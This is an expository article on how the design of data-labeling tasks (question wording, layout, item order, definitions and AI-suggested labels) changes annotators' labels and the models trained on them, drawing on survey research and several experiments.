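# How the design of labeling tasks changes labels and the models trained on them

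## How labels are collected and what survey research predicts

Data labeling, or annotation, is the work of attaching judgments to examples so that a machine-learning system can learn from them. An annotator, usually a person but occasionally a language model, might mark a social media post as hateful or harmless, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Developers collect thousands of these judgments, mostly through web pages. Whoever designs those pages decides how to word the question, which answers to offer, what definitions and examples to include, and what order the items appear in. The annotation instrument is everything an annotator sees and uses to give a label.

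Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that small changes to a questionnaire can shift the answers by ten or twenty percentage points. Annotation looks a lot like filling in a questionnaire, so similar changes to a labeling task might affect the labels and the models trained on them. The term "annotation sensitivity", from Kern, Eckman and colleagues' *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), covers both effects.

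### From a click to a model

Suppose a tweet calls the supporters of a rival football club vermin. An annotator sees the tweet, a short definition of hate speech, the question "Does this tweet contain hate speech?" and two buttons, "yes" and "no". She clicks "no". Two other annotators see the same screen, and one clicks "yes" while the other clicks "no". The project stores each "no" as 0 and the "yes" as 1. Some developers keep all three labels, and others keep only the majority label, which here is 0.

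The labels then train a classifier, a model that assigns items to categories. For a tweet $x$ the classifier outputs a probability $p_\theta(x)$ that the tweet is hate speech, and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_\theta(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_\theta(x_i)) \,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a "yes" label and 0 for a "no". The loss is large when a confident prediction meets the opposite label. With the three labels above and nothing else to fit, it is smallest at a probability of 1/3, the share of annotators who clicked "yes". In effect the classifier estimates how many annotators would click "yes" on that particular screen. If a different screen had tipped one more annotator over, the target would have been 2/3, on the other side of the usual cut-off of 0.5.

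Now the chatbot. A user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response A is a short list of steps, while response B is longer and warns against bleach. An annotator might give each response a rating, a score on a fixed scale, or make a pairwise choice between them. Pairwise choices typically train a reward model, which scores outputs so that a developer can select the best ones or train the chatbot to produce more like them. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

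$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the recorded choices. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. If 60% of annotators prefer B, the best-fitting gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, and if 75% do, it is about 1.10. The basic formula doesn't cover ties, so a developer who offers a tie button has to drop those answers or extend the model.

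Neither formula contains a term for the screen. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, come closer by treating a label as a measurement, a true value plus error:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

$Y_{ijt}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on trial $t$, and $\mu_j$ is the item's true label. Errors come from the item's difficulty ($\beta_j$), the annotator's stable habits ($\rho_i$) and passing circumstances such as tiredness ($\sigma_{ijt}$). If every annotator uses the same screen, the screen's effect on the labels can't be separated from the item terms, $\mu_j$ and $\beta_j$. The annotators can then agree perfectly and all be wrong in the same direction. Changing the screen might reveal this shared error, but studying the annotators' disagreements will not.

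### How people answer a question

Survey methodology, the study of how to collect data by asking people, has a standard account of how people answer questions. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) proposed that people answer attitude questions in four stages. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), which urges AI researchers to borrow from survey methods, lists these stages as comprehension, retrieval, integration and mapping.

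The annotator with the football tweet has to work out what "hate speech" covers and whether football supporters count as a group it can target (comprehension). She recalls the definition from the tutorial, what she knows of football insults, and perhaps the last few tweets she saw (retrieval). She combines these into a judgment, such as "nasty, but not really hate speech" (integration). Then she has to choose between two buttons, neither of which matches her judgment (mapping). People also move backwards through the stages. For example, an extra button labeled "offensive, but not hate speech" would solve her mapping problem, and she would also learn something from it about what the question meant.

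Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, found that the account still generated useful research, but thought it needed to be supplemented with work on motivation and on the social side of answering. The account matters for labeling mostly because it implies that people can form opinions while answering. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most people have no settled opinion on most political issues and answer from whatever ideas come to mind. Similarly, few people can have a settled opinion on which of two answers about carpet cleaning is better before they see them, so they form one on the spot, based partly on the question and the screen.

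### Wording: forbidding and not allowing

In a classic 1941 experiment on question wording, the pollster Donald Rugg randomly split a sample of Americans in two. He asked one half whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it, so the two halves should have matched. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports that 62% would not allow the speeches but only 46% would forbid them, a gap of 16 points. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* and Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* give 75% and 54%, a gap of 21 points. These higher figures probably leave out people with no opinion.

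Researchers still disagree about why. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* credits Chessa and Holleman with the explanation that people set a higher threshold for "forbid" because it sounds like an extreme position they might have to defend. Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News, adds that people without strong views may say no to both forbidding and allowing something, so the side they appear to take depends on the question. If she is right, a labeling task should show the effect mainly on borderline items. Asking "Should this post come down?" instead of "Should this post stay up?" would change few labels for a death threat or a cake recipe but many for the football tweet.

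Later surveys mostly found the gap again, at varying sizes. Brookings' *Is popular rule possible?* reports that in three American experiments from the mid-1970s, 44% to 48% of respondents would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, while about half that share would "forbid" it. Frankovic cites a 1989 survey in which 32% of Americans thought the law should not allow marriages between blacks and whites, while 19% thought it should forbid them. The same survey found almost no gap for a speech by an admitted communist (35% against 34%).

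Klein and colleagues repeated Rugg's experiment in 36 samples with about 6,300 people and found a significant effect in 35 of them. Their pooled estimate is a Cohen's d of 1.96, a difference of nearly two standard deviations, compared with their estimate of 0.65 for Rugg's original. Working back from their test statistic, this implies a gap of roughly 65 to 70 percentage points, several times larger than any in the ordinary surveys. Such an unusually large estimate deserves caution, and the surveys are the better guide to the size of the effect.

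Other wording effects vary more between countries. In *Lack of replication or generalization?*, Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) retested a question about whether a person who opposes religion should "be allowed to speak" or "be allowed the freedom to speak". In 1974, the longer wording had raised approval among Americans from 65.8% to 71.7%. With 23,370 respondents drawn from probability samples in eleven countries, Silber and colleagues found the effect again in the United States and in Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. They link it to how much a country's culture values freedom. Annotator pools are international, so a wording that affects American annotators may have no effect, or a different one, on annotators elsewhere. Eckman and colleagues note that of the workers who labeled data for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human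 feedback, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi.

### Order, contrast and assimilation

What comes just before a question can change the answer, which survey researchers call a context effect. In a 1948 experiment that Silber and colleagues describe, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit communist news reporters. The figure was 73% among people who had first answered whether a communist country should admit American reporters, because they felt bound to offer the fair treatment they had just asked for.

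That effect has replicated in a weaker form. Klein and colleagues replaced the communist bloc with North Korea or another suitable country and found a significant difference in the expected direction in only 36% of their samples. The pooled samples showed a clear effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, which corresponds to a gap of at most about 15 percentage points, compared with 36 points in the original study.

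Labeling tasks show annotators hundreds of similar items in a row and rarely pair questions about reciprocity, so the relevant predictions are contrast and assimilation. In a contrast effect, the previous item pushes the current judgment away from itself, so the football insult looks mild after a tweet calling for violence. In an assimilation effect, the previous item pulls the judgment towards itself, so the insult looks worse after the same tweet. The theory allows both effects, which makes it hard to refute unless a researcher says beforehand which one to expect. Fatigue is hard to distinguish from contrast because either could produce fewer "hateful" labels late in a session, although fatigue depends on how many items an annotator has already done and contrast depends on what those items were.

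Even in surveys, it is often uncertain why question order affects answers. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2020) tested two well-known order effects on 25,640 people in twelve countries. Researchers had attributed one of them, in questions about abortion, to perceptual contrast or to people subtracting the first question's content from the second, but it also appeared in some countries where the conditions for that explanation did not hold. Likewise, an order effect in labels does not show that contrast caused it.

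### Shortcuts and false answers

Going through all four stages takes effort, so some respondents take shortcuts. The psychologist Jon Krosnick's *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) uses the word satisficing for settling on a good enough answer when the best one would take too much thought. In the milder form, respondents search their memory incompletely or weigh what they find carelessly, and in the stronger form they skip both stages.

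Eckman and colleagues collect survey evidence that is specific enough to apply to labeling tasks. Eye-tracking studies show that people do not read every option in a select-all-that-apply list. People also tend to skip instructions and definitions they have to click to see, especially when they think they already know the concept. Some say "yes" whatever the question (acquiescence) or pick the same position in every row of a grid (straightlining). Shortcuts become more common as a survey gets longer. A designer can therefore expect annotators to select fewer labels from a checklist than they would if asked a separate yes/no question about each label. But yes/no questions invite acquiescence, so they might produce too many "yes" answers.

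In pairwise choices, the damage depends on whether the software shuffles the responses' positions. Suppose that 80% of attentive annotators prefer response B, but in 30% of cases the annotator picks whichever response is on the left. With shuffling, B wins 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry gap shrinks from 1.39 to about 0.90. The reward model still ranks B first, but by a smaller margin. If B always appears on the right, it wins only 56% of the time, and a response with a small enough true lead would lose.

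Some respondents go further and give answers they know to be false. When a "yes" brings up follow-up questions, people learn over the course of a survey to say "no", which survey researchers call motivated misreporting. Annotation tools create the same incentive whenever one label takes more work than another. Marking a tweet as hateful may open a menu about the target group, and reporting a car in a photograph may require drawing a box around it. Annotators should therefore underuse the label that takes more work, and increasingly so as they learn how the tool works.

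### How far labeling is a survey

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue that labeling data is like answering a web survey. Annotators and survey respondents both work through a series of prompts with mostly fixed answers, and the questions may be factual (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or a matter of opinion (which response is more helpful?). Both kinds of data collection need accurate answers from people whose judgments represent those of the relevant population. If annotators and respondents do the same mental work, they should make the same kinds of errors. The paper therefore offers hypotheses about wording, splitting up multiple labels, item order, "don't know" buttons, suggested labels, and examples in the instructions that annotators rely on too heavily. It is a position paper, and most of the evidence it cites comes from surveys. The three researchers knew of no research on the wording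 and reading level of labeling instructions.

Their paper also describes the limits of comparing labeling to surveys. Survey respondents answer many different questions and then finish, while annotators answer nearly the same question repeatedly until they stop. Respondents mostly report on themselves, while annotators mostly judge something else. Chew and colleagues describe the true value as belonging to the person in a survey and to the item in most labeling. Surveys are used to estimate a quantity for a population, whereas labels are used to train a model on a pattern. If an error correlates with some feature of the items, a model can learn it even when it would average out in a survey.

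Pay matters too. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, cites an analysis of a forum for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In it, money was by far the workers' most important motive, though they would accept slightly less for a task they enjoyed. Annotators paid per item have a stronger reason to hurry than volunteers in a survey. But an employer can mix in items with known answers and dismiss people who miss them, which a pollster can't do with opinions. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in the course *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, think repetition could make annotators even more prone to these errors than respondents are. Practice could equally make them better at the job.

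Labeling's demand for a correct answer probably weakens the analogy with surveys most. Opinion questions are more open to context effects than factual ones, so an annotator who counts bicycles should be harder to sway than one who decides what is offensive. The item also stays on the screen, so annotators avoid many of the recall errors that survey respondents make when asked about last year's doctor's visits. Beck distinguishes objective tasks, whose purpose is to find the true label, from subjective ones, which are meant to capture disagreement as information worth modeling. Hate speech labeling falls between the two, because all annotators are supposed to apply a written definition but have plenty of room to differ over it. The survey predictions should hold best for preferences between chatbot responses and worst for simple recognition. But a click takes the same effort on any task, so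 shortcuts and motivated misreporting could show up anywhere.

### What a full test needs

Testing these predictions requires an experiment with two or more conditions, each using a different version of the instrument. The experiment has to assign annotators to conditions at random. If one version ran in March and another in June, or if annotators chose their own version, differences between the groups of annotators could be mistaken for effects of the instrument. Every condition also has to use the same items, since otherwise the labels could differ because one condition had nastier tweets.

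To learn how task design affects models as well as labels, researchers have to train a separate model on each condition's labels, with the same architecture and amount of data. They have to repeat the training several times because its results also vary by chance. They must also decide which labels count as correct when they grade the models. Where no independent truth exists, they can grade each model against the labels from every condition, because using only one condition's labels would favor the model trained on them.

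The easiest requirement to overlook is a baseline. Two groups of annotators using the same instrument would still differ somewhat in their labels, and an instrument effect has to exceed that difference. The baseline is larger than it would be if all labels were independent, because labels from the same annotator tend to be similar. Suppose two conditions each have 200 annotators who give 50 labels apiece, and about 30% of the labels are "hateful". If all 10,000 labels in each condition were independent, the two percentages would rarely differ by chance by more than 1.3 percentage points. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same person, that margin grows to about 3.1 points. Statistical methods that account for this clustering can estimate the baseline for labels. For trained models, the most direct method is to run one condition twice with fresh annotators and measure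 how much the two resulting models differ.

### Measures of agreement and accuracy

Agreement between annotators, between conditions or between two models' predictions usually appears as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if labels were assigned to items at random. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative number. The correction for chance matters when labels are rare. If two annotators each call 10% of tweets hateful, random labeling would make them disagree on about 18% of tweets. If they actually disagree on 9%, they agree on 91%, but alpha is only 0.5.

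Rare labels distort plain accuracy as well, since a classifier that never flags anything is right about 90% of the time when 10% of tweets are hateful. Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on positive cases and on negative ones, so this classifier gets (0% + 100%)/2 = 50%. Balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off score above which the classifier flags a tweet. ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering.

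Suppose that, as survey research predicts, a new screen makes annotators a little more likely to click "yes" on every tweet. A classifier trained on their labels will give all tweets higher scores but rank them in almost the same order. Measured against a fixed set of test labels, its ROC-AUC would barely change, but its balanced accuracy could rise or fall, and it could flag considerably more tweets.

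## Experiments that measure only the labels

The cheapest way to test the design of a labeling task is to show people the same items in different versions of the task and count the labels. Even without training a model, researchers can learn something about a future classifier by checking which labels change. If "hateful" labels rise uniformly, the classifier mostly needs a different cut-off, but if a new version changes only the labels of, say, politely worded insults, the classifier will learn a different idea of hate speech.

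### One screen or two

In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (2022), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 1,007 US residents label the same 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They recruited the annotators through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and varied how the screen asked for the label. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, a slide presentation of the experiment by Eckman, Beck and colleagues, gives the wording of each version. Kern and colleagues give the resulting shares of labels.

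| Layout | First question | Follow-up question | Hate speech | Offensive | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | Which category best applies: hate speech, offensive language or neither? | None | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first | Does this tweet contain hate speech? (yes/no) | After a "no": does it contain offensive language? | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first | Does this tweet contain offensive language? (yes/no) | After a "yes": does it contain hate speech? | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

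The last column is the remainder after the other two. It may include some "don't know" answers, because each layout also had a second version with a "don't know" button, making six conditions in all.

In the bottom row, where the offensive language question came first, annotators saw the hate speech question only if they had called the tweet offensive. The 39.3% of judgments labeled hate speech therefore all involved tweets first called offensive, so the smaller 33.8% figure must count only tweets that annotators called offensive but not hateful. Together, the two labels covered about 73% of judgments in this layout, compared with 81% on the single screen and 82% with hate speech first.

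Both shifts are consistent with motivated misreporting, in which annotators choose the answer that saves them a click. When hate speech came first, answering "yes" finished the tweet and answering "no" brought up another question, and annotators labeled more tweets as hate speech than on the single screen. When offensive language came first, answering "no" finished the tweet, and annotators labeled more tweets as neither hateful nor offensive.

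There are other explanations. An annotator who sees only the hate speech question may say "yes" to a merely nasty tweet because she has no other way to object. And someone who considers a calmly worded racist claim hateful but not offensive can't say so if the question about offensive language comes first. These explanations imply different trends over the 20 tweets. Misreporting should grow, since annotators need a few tweets to learn which answer saves a click, while the urge to object through the hate speech question should fade after one or two tweets, once they discover that a milder question follows. Kern and colleagues' 2023 follow-up used layouts that ask both questions about every tweet, which removes the incentive to misreport.

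The larger gaps are too big to be chance. If the researchers split the annotators evenly, about 336 people used each layout and produced some 6,700 labels. According to the slides, differences between annotators explained 3% of the variation in labels. With that much clustering, two groups using the same layout would rarely differ by more than two or three percentage points. The 5.3-point rise in hate speech labels when that question came first and the 7.3-point gap between the two orders both exceed that range, but the 2-point drop when offensive language came first falls within it. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) puts the layout effect at five to seven points, which fits most of the gaps but not the 2-point drop.

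The choice of tweets is a bigger limitation than the number of annotators. With 20 tweets, each accounts for 5% of the labels, so a single tweet that went from unanimously harmless to unanimously hateful would produce a 5-point shift. Several borderline tweets probably each moved a little instead, but the overall percentages would be the same either way. The two cases would affect a classifier quite differently, but 20 tweets are far too few to train one. The slides list the impact on models as a next step.

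### "Don't know" and the previous tweet

A "don't know" button saves annotators from choosing a label they consider wrong, but it also lets them avoid choosing whenever they feel slight doubt. Looking back on the experiment in his dissertation, Beck writes that the value of such an option remains unclear. A developer who adds the button must also decide what to do with the "don't know" answers. Dropping them removes the hardest tweets from the training data, which may make a classifier overconfident on similar tweets.

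The largest difference in the experiment came from the order of the tweets. Annotators called moderately hateful tweets hate speech 51% of the time when they came after a less hateful tweet, and 33% of the time when they came after a more hateful one. This 18-point contrast effect is more than twice the largest layout gap. The slides describe it as "some evidence for order effects", and Beck calls it initial evidence. Like the layout results, it rests on a small set of tweets, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

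If each annotator sees the tweets in a fresh random order, contrast mostly adds noise, because a given tweet follows milder tweets for some people and harsher ones for others. But in active learning, a partly trained model picks the items whose labels would improve it the most. If it picked a long run of similar tweets, or put the harshest ones first, contrast would push many labels in the same direction. According to the slides, "purposeful ordering may backfire". The experiment did not train models on tweets labeled in different orders, so it is still unknown whether the harm would outweigh the savings from active learning.

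Beck also reports that non-native English speakers labeled significantly fewer tweets as hateful, even though all the annotators lived in the United States. Random assignment should have spread these speakers across the six conditions, so this difference doesn't explain the layout effect. But a developer who changes recruitment and the labeling screen at the same time won't know which one changed the labels.

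### Adding a definition

Most hate speech projects start by giving annotators a definition. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, tested whether doing so helps. They collected 541 German tweets about the European refugee crisis by searching for hashtags that people often use as insults. The six researchers first labeled the tweets themselves, with two people labeling each tweet. They knew the published definitions well, yet their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.38.

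They then randomly assigned 56 internet users to one of two online surveys about 20 of the tweets. In one survey, 25 people saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, and judged whether each tweet was hate speech according to that rule. The other 31 people saw no definition and went by their own opinion. Both groups also said whether Twitter should ban each tweet and rated its offensiveness from 1 to 6.

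The definition made no clear difference to the hate speech labels. The group with the definition called 32.6% of the tweets hate speech and the other group 40.3%, a gap that chance could easily produce in samples this small (p = 0.26). The experiment would probably not have detected an effect as large as the one Beck and Eckman's team found for layout. Offensiveness ratings were nearly the same, at 3.49 and 3.42.

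However, people who had seen the definition wanted to ban more of the tweets (32.6%) than people who had not (17.6%, p = 0.01). People without the definition wanted to ban fewer than half as many tweets as they called hateful, while those who had seen it gave the same answer to both questions in all but 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues infer that participants aligned their own opinion with the definition.

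It's equally possible that their opinions didn't change. The definition was Twitter's own rule, which begins with what users "may not" do. Someone who has just said that a tweet breaks that rule would find it hard to then say that Twitter should leave it up. That would be a consistency effect, like the one in the 1948 survey about communist reporters, where people felt bound by the answer they had just given. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because every participant answered the hate speech question first. It also changed two things at once, since one group was both given a definition and asked to apply it instead of giving an opinion.

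The definition also did not reliably make people agree. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions, far below the 0.80 that Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends as a minimum. But the two groups largely agreed on which tweets were worse. The share of people who called a tweet hate speech in one group correlated at 0.895 with the share in the other. If that held for a large collection of tweets, classifiers trained on the two groups' hate speech labels would rank tweets in much the same order and have similar ROC-AUC against a common set of test labels. Classifiers trained on the two groups' "ban" answers would differ more, because the definition nearly doubled the number of positive examples. Ross and colleagues did not train either kind of classifier, but they suggested averaging many labels per tweet and predicting a degree of hatefulness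 instead of a yes or no.

### Why higher agreement can mislead

Whether low agreement is a problem depends on what the labels are for. Ross and colleagues regarded it as a problem that better guidelines should fix. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a descriptive approach, which invites annotators to give their own views, from a prescriptive one, which asks them all to apply the same rule. The paper illustrates the distinction with an experiment in which some annotators judged for themselves whether posts were hateful, while others followed short or long guidelines.

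Suppose a guideline tells annotators to label a tweet hateful only if it contains a slur from a list. Anyone can apply that rule, so alpha will be close to 1. Annotators will label the tweet that calls rival football supporters vermin as harmless, along with every threat that avoids the listed words, but they will label a tweet hateful if it quotes a listed slur to condemn it. They agree because they are answering an easier question than whether a tweet is hateful. These labels are excellent for a company that wants to enforce precisely that list, but poor for a researcher who wants to know which tweets people find hateful. Labels based on people's own opinions would be more valid for that researcher, even though annotators would agree less.

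Training a model won't reveal the mistake if the test labels come from the same guideline. A classifier learns the slur rule easily, so it will look more accurate than one trained on people's opinions. Making the task simpler can raise both agreement and measured accuracy. To find out whether a guideline improved the labels, researchers need to compare them with judgments made without it, such as those of the people a tweet targets or of moderators who have seen the full conversation.

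Low agreement alone doesn't show that a task has elicited annotators' own views either, because annotators who click at random also disagree. The disagreement must follow some pattern. For example, the same people should give similar labels when they return a month later.

### Recalling personal experience first

*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) argues that projects usually record annotators' backgrounds on a form but never prompt them to use what they know. The paper describes a preliminary experiment with an exercise meant to prompt them to do so and to produce more disagreement.

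Before labeling, annotators describe their connection to the topic and read a short story about a local dispute, such as a heated town meeting over housing for undocumented migrants. They then talk with a language model for up to five turns, answering one question at a time about how their own lives relate to the story. The questions steer towards subjects like class, language, race or disability without naming them as categories. The model turns the conversation into a first-person narrative of about 170 words, which the annotator reviews and can reopen while labeling.

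In the experiment, 60 people did the exercise and 44 went straight to labeling. Each person judged ten posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful" and explained every choice in at least 50 words. The researchers wrote all 30 posts to be ambiguous. One reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

The mean harm rating was 3.12 after the exercise and 2.78 without it (p = 0.029). The share of "clearly harmful" ratings rose from 9.5% to 17.3%. Annotators also rated their identity and experience as more relevant to the posts (3.35 compared with 2.94, p = 0.041). Ratings also varied more. The average Shannon entropy per post, which is 0 bits when everyone picks the same option and 2.32 bits when people spread evenly over five options, rose from 1.88 to 2.05 bits, and alpha fell from 0.111 to 0.066.

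Because the sample was so small, the rise in harm ratings is only modest evidence that the exercise had an effect. A rough 95% interval for the rise runs from just above zero to about two thirds of a scale point. The study had two main outcomes, harm and personal relevance, and if the usual 0.05 threshold is split between them, both p-values are slightly too high to meet it. The uneven groups do not explain the rise. More than half of the participants judged immigration posts, and these people made up a larger share of the exercise group. But the mean rating for immigration posts alone, calculated from the published averages, rose from about 2.75 to 3.09, which is close to the overall increase.

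The evidence for more varied labels is weaker. On immigration posts, which had 36 raters with the exercise and 20 without, agreement rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.096. The overall decline in agreement comes from religion and gender, where each condition had only 12 raters. Larger groups also tend to show higher entropy because they are less likely to leave an option unused, though a standard correction suggests that this accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.17-bit increase. A more serious problem is that the test treats the 30 posts as independent. The same 12 people rated all ten religion posts, so one or two with unusual views could have raised the entropy of all ten.

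The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of the exercise's different parts. The comparison group read no story and had no conversation, so reading about a boycott of a bakery over a religious holiday might have made the religion posts look more harmful, whatever the annotator's own experience. After several minutes on the subject, people may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and add that the language model may have added its own interpretation to people's stories. Five of the 12 narratives they checked against the conversations contained at least one unsupported statement. They were also still adjusting the exercise while they ran the immigration part, which also served as a pilot.

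The annotators' written explanations are the best evidence that they were not just guessing. In a subsample of 24 people, 51% of the explanations written after the exercise drew on the annotator's own position or knowledge of how such arguments circulate, compared with 21% of those written without it. Explanations were equally long in both groups, which is evidence against carelessness as the cause of the extra variety. A useful next experiment would have a comparison group read the same story and chat about something unrelated.

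Even if the effect is real, its consequences for a model depend on how a developer uses the labels. A classifier trained on majority labels would get more posts labeled harmful but lose most of the added variety in the ratings. A classifier trained to predict the whole spread of ratings could keep that variety, but 30 posts written to be ambiguous are weak evidence of how much the spread would change on ordinary social media.

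### Correcting a suggested label

Developers increasingly use pre-annotation, in which a model labels the items first and people check the results. Annotators then decide whether to overrule an answer rather than answer the question themselves. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how the design of this checking step affects the labels, using 2,784 annotators from Prolific.

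Each annotator saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" and the question "Is this correct?" (Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers had actually written all the statements themselves and planted errors in some. Unlike hate speech, these items had true answers, which experts had already established.

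The researchers randomly varied three features. Half of the annotators had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The suggestions for the first three tables were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the annotators were told that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75. The researchers measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four with a wrong suggestion and three with a correct one.

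Annotators who had to supply a value made fewer corrections. They let more wrong suggestions through, as motivated misreporting predicts, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Overall, they handled 68% of the suggestions correctly, compared with 66% for the other annotators (p = 0.028). In a regression that adjusted for the annotators' characteristics and time on the task, they still made fewer corrections, but the difference in accuracy disappeared. Neither analysis showed that the requirement reduced accuracy. The unadjusted comparison is arguably the better guide, because typing in values probably changes how long people take, and adjusting for time could then remove part of the effect.

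Saving effort may not be the whole explanation. An annotator who has to find the right value sometimes discovers that it's already on the screen and withdraws her objection. That would explain the drop in false alarms, but not the increase in missed errors.

In a real project, the net effect of the requirement depends on how many of the suggestions are correct. Suppose, for illustration, that it makes annotators miss 3 percentage points more of the errors but reject 9 points fewer of the correct suggestions. With four wrong suggestions out of seven, accuracy rises by about 2 points, as it did here. If 90% of the suggestions were correct, accuracy would rise by almost 8 points, but annotators would still miss more of the model's mistakes, which they are there to catch. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody saves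 effort by marking a suggestion correct.

Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus had a clear effect. The type of error made the biggest difference. Annotators caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of values from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of errors they had to apply the task's definitions to recognise. If people miss errors of understanding much more often than typing errors, the resulting labels will contain a systematic mistake that a model can learn.

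Annotators who had expressed a more favorable view of AI in a survey a week earlier also let more errors through. Fewer than half of the annotators had taken that survey. Also, nobody can assign attitudes at random, so skeptical annotators may have some other trait that makes them careful. The correlation might still be useful to a developer choosing annotators.

Every annotator saw suggestions, so the experiment compares ways of checking them but doesn't show whether people would have read the tables more accurately on their own. The researchers regret not including a condition without suggestions. They also didn't train a model on the checked values.

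### Suggestions for subjective labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, did include people who saw no suggestions. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators could give each excerpt one or more of 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" or "Mistrust or Skepticism", or none. Five people labeled each excerpt in every condition, and a label counted if at least three chose it. In total, 410 people took part, including those in smaller repetitions with another language model and with conversations from Boston.

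One group worked unaided. The other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, in one of three forms: a line of "suggested tags" under the excerpt, the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, or answer options that were already highlighted. Majorities in the unaided group chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. In the other groups, majorities chose between 81% and 87% of the suggested labels, depending on the form, and telling people that the tags came from AI didn't discourage them from choosing those labels.

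The form of the suggestions did affect how often all the annotators agreed with them. All five chose the label for 8% of GPT-4's suggestions when unaided, and for 38% when the options were already highlighted. Annotators have to undo a highlighted option they disagree with, but they can ignore a line of text. Satisficing would have this effect, since agreeing takes less effort than objecting.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher could conclude from the labels about what persuades people to get vaccinated. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose "Basing decisions on data" for 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. With suggestions in plain text, a majority chose it for 19, and it tied for second most common.

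The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4 misled the annotators. People tend to skip options in long checklists, and this one had 20 labels. Some of the 15 additional excerpts may really have been about data, and the suggestions may have helped annotators notice what unaided annotators had overlooked. Or annotators may have picked up a looser definition of the label from GPT-4's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, so both explanations remain possible. People who saw suggestions felt more confident than those who didn't and did equally well on simple comprehension checks. They weren't faster, but they spent some of their time rating the suggestions.

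The suggestions had a clearer effect on the models' measured performance. The researchers scored GPT-4's labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when scored against the majority labels of annotators who worked unaided, and 0.79 when scored against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were identical in both cases, so the score rose only because the annotators' labels were closer to them. Meta's Llama 3.1, which the researchers tested in the same way, went from 0.44 to 0.79.

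Shared suggestions also raise agreement between annotators, which many projects use to judge their labels. Beck notes that studies reporting good results from pre-annotation often rely on agreement. But agreement can rise even when accuracy falls. In a hypothetical example, suppose half of the items are truly positive and two annotators are each right 80% of the time, independently. They agree on 68% of the items, and alpha is 0.36. Now suppose both see the same suggestions, which are right 75% of the time, and each accepts the suggestion without thinking in 80% of cases and judges for herself in the rest. Their accuracy falls to 76%, but they agree on about 88% of the items, and alpha rises to 0.75.

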